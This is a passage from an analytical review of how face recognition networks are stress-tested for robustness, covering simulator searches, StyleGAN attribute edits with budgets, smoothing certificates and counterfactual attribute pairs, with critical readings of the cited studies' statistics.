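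In a larger experiment that allows a better comparison, the team varied 62 parameters (30 for shape, 30 for texture, and two for the horizontal and vertical angle of the head) and tested four networks. Accuracy was between 34% and 58% under the search, but at least 99.8% on 1,000 random faces drawn evenly from the allowed range. The team also tried 1,000 faces from a bell-shaped distribution and 100 runs of random optimisation, a simpler search that takes random steps.

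The table below presents roughly comparable results for these methods. For the two searches, it shows the percentage of runs that found a failure. For random sampling, it shows the chance that 200 faces would include at least one failure, calculated from the failure rates in the samples of 1,000. CosFace is a training loss similar to ArcFace, and MobileNet is a small network designed for phones.

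| Network | Learned search | Random optimisation | 200 bell-shaped draws | 200 even draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 51 | 7 | 75 | 18 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 43 | 14 | 55 | 18 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 66 | 27 | 99 | 33 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 42 | 4 | 33 | 0 |

The learned search found failures far more often than random optimisation, so the reward seems to guide it. But for three of the four networks, 200 draws from the bell-shaped distribution would probably have succeeded even more often. One reason is that these draws are extreme, with a standard deviation half the width of the allowed range. About a third of the values would fall outside that range unless the software cut them off at the limits. The calculated percentages are rough, because the bell-shaped samples contained only 2 to 23 failures per network.

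Ruiz and colleagues also claim that the search is 400% more efficient than random sampling. For the first network in the table, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 steps, while uniform random sampling found one in 1,000 samples. That makes the search about four times as efficient, but a second failure in the uniform sample would have halved this ratio. Sampling from a bell-shaped distribution found seven failures in 1,000 samples, a higher rate than the search achieved. If each step renders several faces, as the algorithm allows, the search is less efficient than these figures suggest.

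These percentages do not measure how often the networks would fail in real use. Real faces cluster around the average, whereas uniform sampling makes an extreme jaw as likely as an ordinary one, and the search is designed to find rare combinations. Because both images in every pair showed the same person, the results also do not show when the networks confuse two different people.

The search is valuable mainly for the failures it finds. Many of the faces that caused failures had a long nose, a tucked jaw, very pale or very dark skin, or mismatched left and right halves. One network's failures occurred across the range of the first two shape parameters, which roughly control face height and width, but rarely where the third and fourth were near average. The third and fourth change the jaw and the outline of the head in ways that are obvious in profile but hardly visible from the front.

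This suggests that some of the failures may occur because a frontal photograph contains little information about the features that stand out in profile. Any observer, including a person, may then struggle to match the two. To test whether the third and fourth shape parameters matter, Ruiz and colleagues propose holding them near their average and checking whether the search still finds failures. They did not run this test.

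Comparing networks with people can make a search more informative. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six networks, with the same basic design but different training, predicted similarity judgements from 864 people. No network did significantly better than another on random frontal faces from a simulator. The team then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. On those pairs, two networks trained on simulated faces, one to identify people and one to reproduce images, did significantly worse than the other four.

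When heads were turned, random pairs already revealed some differences between the networks, and the search enlarged many of those differences without reversing any. Used this way, a search picks out the faces that best distinguish between competing explanations of what networks have learned, but it doesn't measure how often a network fails.

### Regions of failure

A single failing face could be a fluke of its exact parameter settings. To find out how far a failure extends, Ruiz and colleagues place a grid over the parameters and start at the failing face. Their algorithm tests the neighbouring points, each one grid step away in one parameter. Whenever a neighbour also fails, the algorithm adds it to the region and tests that point's remaining neighbours. It stops when no point in the region has an untested neighbour.

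With $n$ parameters, each point has up to $2n$ neighbours, and the number of points in a region can grow exponentially with $n$. The team therefore varied only two parameters, one for shape and one for texture, and compared a neutral frontal face with an open-jawed profile. Only the ArcFace version of CBAM-ResNet50 had a failing region, so a failing region in one network is weak evidence about another. The MobileNet's scores stayed far above its threshold everywhere. All four networks had trained on the same photographs, so the differences must come from their designs, their losses or chance in training.

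The score changes almost continuously with the parameters, so if one face is clearly below the threshold, very similar faces should be too. Finding a region of failures around that face is therefore not surprising. It matters more how large the region is and whether it contains faces that real people might have. Ruiz and colleagues plot the region but don't report its size.

They believed they were the first to explore such regions in a simulator's parameters, which can be true only for faces, because Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, had already done so for object classifiers. Hamdi and Ghanem fit a box around a starting point so that a classifier is reliable, or unreliable, throughout the box, and they used the size of these regions to compare networks. In one example, a small change in viewing angle reduced a classifier's confidence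 that an image showed a teapot from 100% to almost zero. They also found "traps", where a classifier failed in the middle of a range of angles at which it was otherwise very confident. InceptionV3 was more accurate than ResNet50 on ordinary photographs but less robust to changes in viewing angle. Their method evaluates the classifier at all $2^n$ corners of a box in $n$ parameters, so it too is practical only for a few parameters.

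### From simulated faces to photographs

Head angle is fairly easy to study in both simulated faces and photographs, because software can estimate it from a photograph. But Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are unlikely to find a real person who closely matches a simulated face defined by 60 shape and texture parameters. The evidence on whether failures involving shape and texture also occur with photographs is therefore indirect.

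In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) present a similar testing system for object classifiers and report that its findings carried over to physical objects. But a failure in simulation can come from the simulated object as well as from the property under test. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised only 17.5% of images of a simulated bowl, compared with 84% of photographs of bowls.

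In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks rank in the same order on generated face images as on photographs, using 24 networks, 12 generated collections and 7 real ones. For the two best generated collections, the rank correlation with the real ones averaged 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was lowest, at −0.52 and 0.03, for the two collections designed specifically for evaluation. Realistic generated faces can therefore be used to compare networks, but a collection may be unreliable even if it was designed for evaluation.

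The agreement was weaker for extreme cases. Error rates on MorphFace, one of the two best collections, had a correlation of 0.98 with those on real faces when the threshold made false matches and missed matches equally common. The correlation was 0.78 when the threshold was strict enough to exclude every false match, because that threshold depended on the single most similar impostor pair. An adversarial search also targets extreme cases, so its findings may be less likely than average results to hold for real faces. The comparison is loose because the extreme cases here were pairs of different people, and most of the collections came from image generators without a 3D model.

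### Shape against texture

A simulator stores the shape of a head separately from its texture, the pattern of colour on its surface, so researchers can distort one without changing the other. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a 10-layer network to name 2,000 simulated people. They then distorted the faces of two of them by adding random noise to the parameters that define a person's shape or texture, at 0.8 times the size of those parameters. The network still named every face correctly when the shape was distorted, but its accuracy fell by about 55% when the texture was distorted.

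They then raised the shape noise to five times the level that defines an identity, which produced grotesque heads. The network still recognized 97% of one person's distorted faces as that person, and 94% of the other's. According to Xu and colleagues, even the milder shape changes make a face look like a different person to a human observer, while the texture changes seem to leave the identity intact.

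Object classifiers can show a similar preference. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes a test on images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. The VGG-16 network chose the texture in 82.8% of its correct decisions, whereas people chose the shape in 95.9% of theirs. When Leclerc and colleagues covered simulated objects in animal skin, accuracy on objects that the classifier had previously recognised fell by 90% to 95%. The preference is weaker in some other networks. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five top-performing networks identified objects by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, whereas people were correct 87% of the time when they had to rely on shape.

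Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, reached a conclusion about faces that seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' conclusion. They edited frontal photographs of 48 women and compared the embeddings that two networks produced. Some edits changed the spacing of features by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down. Others replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. In both networks, changing the spacing moved the embedding more than replacing features did, especially in the lower half of the face.

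The spacing edits also changed more of the image than the feature edits did. To see whether this explained the result, Strehle and colleagues made the same comparison on the raw pixels. The spacing edits had a larger effect there too, but the gap was much wider in the embeddings. The networks therefore amplified differences in spacing relative to differences in features. The result still depends on the size of the edits, so it doesn't prove that spacing matters more in general. The experimenter adjusted the spacing until the change was just noticeable by eye, while the size of the feature edits depended on whose eyes or mouth the team pasted in.

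Some of the apparent conflict comes from terminology. Swapping a mouth changes its shape as well as its colours, so the tests on photographs compare spacing with features, not shape with texture. Terminology can't explain all of the conflict, because strong noise in a 3D shape also changes the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. If networks are so sensitive to spacing, it is still puzzling that they recognised the simulated faces as the same people.

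More importantly, Strehle and colleagues measured how far an embedding moved but not whether the move would change a decision. The network of Xu and colleagues had to choose one of 2,000 names and could not reject a face. A distorted face's embedding could move very far and still be nearer to the correct identity than to the other 1,999. Suppose its similarity to the original person fell from 0.90 to 0.25, while its similarity to the next-best person was 0.10. A classifier would still give the right name, but a verification system with a threshold of 0.28 would reject the match. The 97% and 94% figures therefore don't show that a verification system would accept such faces.

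Findings about the network's inner layers are consistent with this explanation. Xu and colleagues found that the layer just before the decision responded to many features of shape, only some of which affected the chosen name. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for object classifiers. AlexNet tends to classify objects by texture, but a simple classifier using the output of its convolutional layers could identify an object's shape with 77.9% accuracy and its texture with 65.6%. A network can thus represent shape well but make little use of it in its final answer.

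Differences in training probably explain part of the disagreement too. The simulated training images varied in age, expression, pose and lighting, but not in make-up or camera, which may have made texture an unusually reliable clue to identity. Strehle and colleagues used networks trained on real photographs, in which skin colour and fine detail vary for many reasons unrelated to identity.

A network's training task also affects how well it represents face shape, even when the images stay the same. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained five networks, each on a different task, with faces from the same kind of simulator. They tried to reconstruct the 3D shape of each face from the network's internal representation. The reconstructions were most accurate for two networks trained to reproduce images of faces, less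 accurate for two classifiers trained to name people, and least accurate for a network trained to place images of the same person close together. Face recognition systems are also trained to identify people, so part of the neglect of shape that Xu and colleagues found may extend beyond their classifier.

The results conflict less than they seem to. A network can learn to identify simulated people while making little use of 3D shape, though the evidence for this comes from one small network and two test identities. Networks trained on photographs can still respond strongly to the spacing of facial features. It is still unclear whether shape or texture matters more for verification. To test this directly, researchers could take pairs of faces that differ only in shape or only in texture, by amounts that people judge to be equal, and show them to a network trained on photographs. They could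 then count how many pairs of each kind fall below the threshold.

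## Changing facial attributes within a budget

The simulator that Ruiz and colleagues searched has settings for head shape, skin texture and pose, but not for age or eyeglasses. An image generator trained on photographs can change both. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) used such a generator to search for edits that made a network mistake a person for somebody else. The search could adjust five attributes, each within a set limit. The attributes it changes most, relative to their limits, should indicate what the network is most sensitive to. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2023 as *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*.

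### Five directions in a generator

The generator, StyleGAN, turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic face. The numbers have no labels, but moving the code in certain directions changes one recognisable attribute. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found such directions for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for every attribute. For each attribute, they took the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. The attribute's direction is perpendicular to this boundary. Moving a code one way along the eyeglasses direction adds glasses, and moving it the other way removes them.

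Pérez and colleagues stack the five directions as the rows of a matrix $V$. If $w$ is the code of the original face and $G$ is the generator, the edited face is

$$G(w + V^\top \delta)$$

where $\delta$ holds only five numbers, one for each attribute. This leaves the search little room to hide pixel noise in the image.

The five directions are not completely separate. In tests by Shen and colleagues, moving a face along the age direction raised its eyeglasses score by 0.20, about half the 0.41 that the eyeglasses direction produced. An edit labeled as a change of age may therefore be partly a change of eyeglasses.

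### A budget for each attribute

One unit along the gender direction changes a face more than one unit along the smile direction, so a single limit for all five attributes would make little sense. Pérez and colleagues set the budget at 0.8 for smile, 0.5 each for pose, age and eyeglasses, and 0.2 for gender. They chose these values by looking at many generated faces and judging how far each attribute could change before the face arguably belonged to someone else. They didn't check their judgement with other viewers.

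Writing $\epsilon_i$ for the budget of attribute $i$, an edit is allowed if

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\epsilon_i}\right)^2} \le 1$$

The left side is the size of the edit. The allowed edits fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is longest in the smile direction and shortest in the gender direction. An edit that uses the whole smile budget can't change anything else, and one that uses all five budgets equally can use only about 45% of each. The ellipsoid has about 16% of the volume of a box with the same limits, so the condition rules out most combinations of large changes. This is sensible because a face that is older, turned, smiling and wearing new glasses may no longer look like the same person, even if each change would be acceptable alone.

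### The search and its results

The search is projected gradient descent with white-box access, applied to the five attribute numbers instead of the pixels. Each step raises a loss $L$, which is high when the network gives the right person a low probability. If a step leaves the ellipsoid, the projection moves it to the nearest point on the surface, which is

$$\delta_i^* = \frac{\delta_i}{1 + \lambda/\epsilon_i^2}$$

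A simple numerical search finds the value of $\lambda$ that puts the result on the surface. Changes to attributes with small budgets shrink the most. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the smile change keeps 86% of its value, the pose change 71% and the gender change 29%.

Pérez and colleagues generated one image each of 100,000 people and ran the search on 5,000 of them. Each search took ten steps from each of ten random starting points. It succeeded if the network rated the edited face as more similar to one of the other 99,999 people than to the original. They tested an ArcFace network and two FaceNet models, one trained on CASIA-WebFace and the other on the VGGFace2 dataset.

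The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, when the search could change all five attributes and when it could change only one.

| Network | All five | Pose | Age | Gender | Smile | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 95.6 |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 76.9 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 88.7 |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 71.0 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 86.2 |

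Many of the failures required changing several attributes together. For ArcFace, the five single-attribute searches produced failures on 0.6%, 1.1%, 0%, 0.1% and 4.4% of faces, so at most 6.2% of faces failed when only one attribute changed. The combined search produced failures on 15.1%. Testing one attribute at a time would therefore miss at least 59% of the ArcFace failures. The same calculation gives at least 23% and 16% for the two FaceNet models.

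This test, like that of Xu and colleagues, has no threshold, so its robust accuracies are not rates of missed matches in verification. An edited face that scores 0.60 against its original still fails if a stranger scores 0.61. The test is easier than real use in one respect, because the gallery contains the same image that the search edits. The network therefore starts from a perfect match, whereas two photographs of a real person already differ in lighting, camera and expression.

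Accuracy also depends on how many strangers are in the gallery. As the gallery grew from 5,000 people to a million, robust accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the gallery's size.

Scaling all five budgets together had a much larger effect. At a quarter of the usual limits, ArcFace was right 98.3% of the time and the FaceNet models 95.4% and 93.3%. At eight times the limits, ArcFace fell to 4.1%, below the FaceNet models at 12.6% and 7.3%. But an edit that large may well turn the face into a different person's, in which case not matching it to the original is correct, so ArcFace's lower score is no reason to call it the least robust of the three.

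Like any robust accuracy, the figures at the usual limits are upper bounds. ArcFace's robust accuracy was 99.2% with one step from one starting point and 83.0% with 20 steps from each of 20 starting points. The second figure is close to the reported 84.9%, so more steps or starting points would probably not lower the accuracy much.

The generator may have caused some of the failures. Among randomly chosen examples, Pérez and colleagues saw originals that StyleGAN had already damaged and children's faces that changed in unpredictable ways. They don't say how common such cases were, so it is unclear how many of the 753 ArcFace failures involve a natural-looking face that a person would still recognise.

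### Which attributes the search changed most

For each successful edit, the share of the budget spent on attribute $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\delta_i^2/\epsilon_i^2}{\sum_j \delta_j^2/\epsilon_j^2}$$

If an edit uses half the eyeglasses budget and a quarter of the age budget, eyeglasses get an 80% share and age gets 20%, because each share is the square of the fraction used, divided by the sum of the squares. Pérez and colleagues divide by the square root of that sum, which gives the same result when an edit uses the total budget. Each edit counts as votes for the attributes in proportion to their shares. The attribute with the most votes ranks first, and the procedure repeats with the remaining attributes. A statistical test then checks whether each attribute differs from the one ranked just below it.

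Eyeglasses ranked first for all three networks, and smile and gender ranked in the last two places. ArcFace's order was eyeglasses, pose, age, smile, gender, and the difference between each attribute and the next was statistically significant. Both FaceNet models had the order eyeglasses, age, pose, gender, smile, but the differences between pose and gender and between gender and smile were not significant. Smile and gender therefore rank clearly below the other attributes only for ArcFace.

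Pérez and colleagues conclude that the networks rely disproportionately on whether a person is wearing eyeglasses. This matters in practice because people often put on and take off their glasses, and the team suggests storing photographs of each person with and without them. The result is less clear as an explanation of the network, because glasses also cover part of the eyebrows and the skin around the eyes. A network that gave no weight to the glasses themselves could still lose information it needs.

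The comparison between eyeglasses and other attributes isn't quite even, either. The budget allows some edits that add or remove glasses entirely, but it allows gender to shift only a small part of the way along its scale. Eyeglasses may rank first partly because they can change completely within the budget.

### How much of the ranking comes from the budgets

A calculation that neither version of the paper contains shows what ranking to expect from the budgets alone. For small edits, the loss is roughly linear:

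$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for attribute $i$. The allowed edit that raises this loss the most is

$$\delta_i = \frac{\epsilon_i^2 g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \epsilon_j^2 g_j^2}}$$

and putting it into the formula for the shares gives

$$p_i = \frac{\epsilon_i^2 g_i^2}{\sum_j \epsilon_j^2 g_j^2}$$

An attribute's share is proportional to its budget squared times its gradient squared. If the network were equally sensitive to one unit of every attribute, the gradients would cancel and the shares would depend only on the budgets. The squared budgets add up to 1.43, of which smile contributes 0.64 and gender 0.04.

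| Attribute | Budget | Expected share with equal gradients | Place for ArcFace | Place for both FaceNet models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.8 | 45% | 4th | 5th |
| Pose | 0.5 | 17% | 2nd | 3rd |
| Age | 0.5 | 17% | 3rd | 2nd |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 17% | 1st | 1st |
| Gender | 0.2 | 3% | 5th | 4th |

Smile had by far the largest budget, so it should have come first, but it came fourth or fifth. This is good evidence that the networks are not very sensitive to smiling. For smile to rank below an attribute with a budget of 0.5, its gradient must be less than about 63% of that attribute's.

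Gender's low rank is much weaker evidence, because gender would also rank last for a network equally sensitive to all five attributes. The FaceNet models may even be more sensitive to gender than to smile. If the two attributes take up similar shares despite budgets of 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile, the gradient for gender must be about four times as large. For ArcFace, the ranking implies only that the gradient for gender is less than four times as large as the gradient for smile.

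These ratios are rough because the loss isn't linear, glasses can appear suddenly as the code moves, and ten steps may not reach the best edit. The units are also the generator's own, and a unit of gender probably changes a face more than a unit of smile does, which is why the team gave gender a smaller budget. Pérez and colleagues conclude only that changing gender within its budget rarely fools the networks, which the single-attribute results support. This doesn't show that gender has little effect on how the networks represent a face.

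In an independent test, Shen and colleagues moved generated faces along the same five directions, without Pérez and colleagues' budgets, and measured how much the identity features of another face recognition network changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the latent space that Pérez and colleagues used, the change was 0.46 for pose, 0.40 for gender, 0.37 for eyeglasses, 0.28 for age and 0.21 for smile. The edits were broadly similar in strength, each raising its own attribute's score by 0.41 to 0.54. Smile again had the smallest effect, but gender had the second largest.

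Pérez and colleagues varied the budgets only by scaling all five together, which leaves the expected shares unchanged. Repeating the search with a larger budget for gender alone would show how much gender's rank depends on its budget.

### Why a second search found so few failures

The same team also ran Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which searches for the smallest edit that fools the network, with no upper limit on its size. It found an edit for each of the 5,000 faces, but very few were within the allowed size of 1: 3 for ArcFace, 10 for the FaceNet model trained on CASIA-WebFace and 13 for the other FaceNet model. The average sizes were 3.17, 2.68 and 2.44, respectively.

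This is not evidence that the networks are robust, because projected gradient descent had already found allowed edits for 753, 1,154 and 1,449 of the same faces. FAB is designed to find the smallest successful edit, but for at least 750 faces it returned an edit for ArcFace that was larger than one known to exist.

The most likely reason is the number of people in the gallery. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between two identities as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. Checking the boundary with every other person would take too much computation, so Pérez and colleagues used a version that considers one wrong identity at a time, and tried ten for each face. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced this version for classifiers with many classes, such as those for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.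 Ten classes are about 1% of the wrong answers there, but ten people are only 0.01% of a gallery of 100,000, so they will often not include the person most easily confused with the edited face.

Further tests on ArcFace support this explanation. The average edit size fell from 22.1 with one starting point and one wrong identity to 2.6 with 20 of each. Taking more steps made little difference. With a single starting point, the average was 7.7 whether FAB took 5, 10 or 20 steps. Pérez and colleagues infer that the steps themselves are probably "sub-optimal", so having too few wrong identities may not be the only problem.

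FAB also produced a different ranking. Gender came first for ArcFace and for the FaceNet model trained on CASIA-WebFace, and third for the other FaceNet model. Smile came last for all three. Pérez and colleagues argue that the rankings differ because edits inside the allowed region reveal disproportionate sensitivity, while FAB's larger edits, which may turn the face into another person, reveal what the network relies on to tell people apart.

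The linear calculation suggests a simpler explanation. If the loss were linear, the smallest edit that fools the network would change the attributes in the same proportions as the most damaging edit of a fixed size, so the two rankings would agree. They probably disagree because FAB's edits are too large for the linear approximation to hold, and because FAB often misses the smallest edit. FAB's single-attribute results also conflict with its combined ranking. Gender came first in that ranking, but FAB needed an average edit of size 28.9 to fool ArcFace when it could change only gender, compared with 3.4 for pose. Pérez and colleagues call the single-attribute results unreliable.

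Smile ranks low in both searches and in the test by Shen and colleagues. Gender's rank changes with the method, so none of these rankings is a reliable measure of how much gender matters.

### What a certificate guarantees

A search that finds nothing can't prove that no failure exists. Certification tries to provide such a proof. Pérez and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee. In this setting, it works as follows:

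1. Add random noise to the five attribute numbers of a face many times, and generate an image each time.
2. Pass all the images through the recognition network and average its answers. This average defines a new, smoothed network, whose answer is the identity with the highest average probability.
3. Compare the probability of that identity, $p_A$, with that of the runner-up, $p_B$.

If the noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the smoothed network provably gives the same answer for every edit shorter than

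$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. The reasoning is that a short edit only shifts the cloud of noisy images slightly, so most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the original one, and the average can't change by much.

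Pérez and colleagues did this for 500 people, using 10,000 noisy images per person to estimate $p_A$. The average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace and 0.58 and 0.53 for the two FaceNet models. They call the share of faces certified for the allowed region "remarkably low" and conclude that "certification demonstrates these models can be fooled by stronger attacks".

That conclusion doesn't follow, for two reasons. First, the certificate applies to the smoothed network, which averages over thousands of edited faces, not to the original network that the searches tested. Second, even for the smoothed network, a certificate gives only a distance within which the answer is safe. Cohen and colleagues explain that such methods may fail to certify an input even when no harmful perturbation exists. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise describes a smoothing certificate as a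 lower bound.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their guarantee is "tight", meaning that for any edit longer than $R$, some network with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ would change its answer. The network under test might not, so tightness doesn't make the argument valid. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) makes this distinction explicit by defining a perfect certificate, based on everything about the network, and measuring how far a certificate based on responses to noise falls short of it.

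The gap can be large in an extreme case, such as a network that recognises a person after every allowed edit and after no others. No allowed edit could fool this network. But if the noise has the same shape as the allowed region, as in one of the settings that Pérez and colleagues used, only about 4% of it falls inside the region in five dimensions. The network would therefore name the right person in about 4% of the noisy images. The standard procedure needs more than half, so it would give no certificate. Less noise would keep more of the images inside the region, but it would also limit the radius. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smallest value in the study, even 10,000 correct answers out of 10,000 would certify a radius of only about 0.32, less than the budget of every attribute except gender.

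The average radii also look less alarming when compared with the budgets. A ball needs a radius of 0.8 to contain the whole allowed region, but only because the budget for smile is so large. A ball with ArcFace's average radius of 0.67 leaves out only edits that use more than half their allowance on smile, the attribute that seems to matter least. When Pérez and colleagues used noise shaped like the allowed region, they converted each certified region into a ball of equal volume, and the average radii were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.44. The same conversion gives the allowed region a radius of 0.46. The average certified region is therefore about as large as the allowed one, although many faces could still have small certificates or none.

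In experiments, stronger searches found more failures. Doubling both the steps and the starting points lowered ArcFace's robust accuracy to 83.0%, but this small change hardly supports the team's description of the networks as "extremely vulnerable".

### Rankings in papers about attacks

Researchers who want to fool a network also rank attributes to decide which to change first. In *Adv-Attribute*, Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022) edited smile, eyeglasses, moustache, blur and pale skin to make one person's face match another's. At each step, their method estimates how much each attribute would raise the similarity to the target and updates the most useful one. For the same target, the most frequently chosen attributes differed between source faces.

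Statistical tests by Pérez and colleagues show which attributes take up more of the budget across hundreds of failures, but the order for a particular face could be quite different from any overall ranking. For example, a model may have different weak points for a person who always wears glasses than for one who never does.

Jia and colleagues also gained little from choosing the best attribute. Without that step, their success rates of 32% to 50% fell by between 0.6 and 3.8 percentage points. Their method adds free noise to each attribute's list of 512 numbers, so an edit labelled "smile" may include changes unrelated to smiling. That makes their selections harder to interpret than the five numbers that Pérez and colleagues adjust.

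Khedr, Xiong and He (2023) used a simpler measure in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*. For each image, their method, SAA-StarGAN, makes one complete edit per attribute, computes the similarity score between the edited and original faces, and ranks the attributes from lowest score to highest. In black-box attacks that aimed to match another person, following this order raised the average success rate by 13 to 30 percentage points over a random order. The ranking therefore contains useful information about what affects the score.

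Khedr and colleagues set no budget to make their edits comparable. If adding a hat lowers the score more than adding a smile, the network may be more sensitive to hats, or the generator may have changed more of the picture. The researchers don't need to know which, since either would help an attack. The difference matters for a diagnosis, and a budget only partly helps to separate the two explanations, because someone has to decide what size of hat edit is equivalent to a given smile edit.

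## Controlled attribute edits and differences between demographic groups

A researcher can add an ordinary hat to many faces, change nothing else, and count how often the network stops recognising the person. This measures the hat's average effect, which a search for the worst-case edit cannot do, though it may miss rare combinations that such a search would find. Deciding how large the edit should be also matters less than in a worst-case search.

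Let $g_a(x)$ be face $x$ after an edit to attribute $a$. With $n$ counterfactual pairs and a threshold $t$, the share of missed matches is

$$M_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i,\, g_a(x_i)) < t\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the similarity score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. If 5 of 75 people no longer match themselves once they wear sunglasses, $M_a$ is 6.7%. We can blame the sunglasses only if the edit changed nothing else.

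### Building pairs that differ in one attribute

Photographs of real people rarely differ in only one attribute, and image editors often change more than the user asked for. In *CounterFace*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by generating far more image pairs than they needed and discarding those that failed automatic checks. The final version, from June 2026, has 11,821 pairs. They cover 20 attributes, including accessories, hair, facial hair, make-up and skin tone, in eight groups: East Asian, Indian, Black and White men and women.

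The team prompted an image generator with the names of 150 celebrities per group, because names produced more varied and consistent faces than descriptions did. Two editing tools then added or removed one attribute at a time, which gave 144,000 candidate pairs. A pair had to meet three requirements to pass: the edited face looked natural and still showed the same person (validity), the intended attribute had changed (correctness), and the other listed attributes had not (specificity). Unavoidable changes, such as a face mask hiding a smile, did not violate specificity.

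The researchers used commercial models that interpret images, such as GPT-4o, to check the attributes, and other software to look for distortions. They did not check identity automatically, because a face recognition network would have favoured pairs that it could already match. Instead, they tuned the editing tools by hand. In total, 26,733 pairs passed the validity and correctness tests, and fewer than half of those also passed the specificity test.

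In a survey of 900 people, at least one respondent thought that both images showed the same person in 96.9% of the surveyed pairs, and a majority thought so in 95.0%. At least one respondent agreed that the full set of requirements was met in 84% of the pairs the software had accepted, but a majority agreed in only 62.6%. Respondents had to judge 18 attributes on each of two faces, and someone who is 99% accurate on each attribute would get all 36 right only 70% of the time. Majority votes remove many such mistakes, but not cases where most respondents differ from the software on what counts as a smile or heavy make-up. Some of the accepted pairs probably contain unintended changes.

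Unintended changes to other attributes can greatly affect error rates. When Ramesh and colleagues dropped the specificity requirement, which excludes edits that alter other attributes, the share of missed matches for White men with a thick beard rose from 2.7% to 28.0% on Amazon's Rekognition and from 2.7% to 25.3% on AdaFace. Part of the increase may come from stronger edits, because the specificity check may also have favored faint beards, which are less likely than full ones to alter other attributes.

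### Which changes break a match

The team tested two commercial services, Rekognition and Face++, and the open networks AdaFace, ArcFace, FaceNet and MagFace (another relative of ArcFace). They set each system's threshold to accept one in 1,000 impostor pairs. The table gives the percentage of missed matches for six attributes, averaged over the eight groups.

| System | Glasses | Sunglasses | Face mask | Thick beard | Bald | Smile |
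|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | 0 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| AdaFace | 0.2 | 19.1 | 24.8 | 22.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| MagFace | 1.7 | 24.2 | 46.7 | 31.2 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| Face++ | 3.0 | 43.0 | 75.7 | 36.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| ArcFace | 12.9 | 39.2 | 73.0 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 13.3 |
| FaceNet | 9.4 | 52.5 | 66.4 | 46.2 | 58.7 | 1.3 |

Sunglasses, masks and beards, which cover part of the face, cause many missed matches on every system. Scarves, headbands and changes of hair colour cause very few, except on ArcFace. The systems differ most on baldness. Edits for baldness left more artefacts than other edits made with the same tool, but AdaFace received the same images as FaceNet and missed only 1.3% of them. FaceNet must therefore respond much more strongly than AdaFace to the missing hair, the artefacts, or both.

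These percentages don't predict error rates for photographs. The team compared each edited face with its own original, so the network starts from a perfect match, as in the search by Pérez and colleagues, and an attribute may lower the score a lot without causing any missed matches. On the other hand, the thresholds are high, at 0.55 for this ArcFace network and 0.76 for FaceNet, compared with 0.28 and 0.42 for the public versions that Yang and colleagues calibrated on photographs. Ramesh and colleagues calibrated theirs on generated faces, and a network may score different generated people as more similar than different real people. When Ramesh and colleagues relaxed the thresholds to accept 1% of impostor pairs, FaceNet's missed matches for baldness fell from 58.7% to 7.5%, and AdaFace's for masks from 24.8% to 3.9%.

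The results for glasses only partly agree with the worst-case search by Pérez and colleagues, which ranked eyeglasses first for ArcFace and FaceNet. On FaceNet, glasses caused seven times as many missed matches as smiling did. On ArcFace, the two caused about the same number, and on Rekognition and AdaFace combined, glasses caused one missed match in about 1,200 comparisons. The findings are compatible because the search looks for the most harmful glasses on each face and can combine them with a change of age or pose. But the advice to store photographs of people with and without glasses seems less urgent for newer systems.

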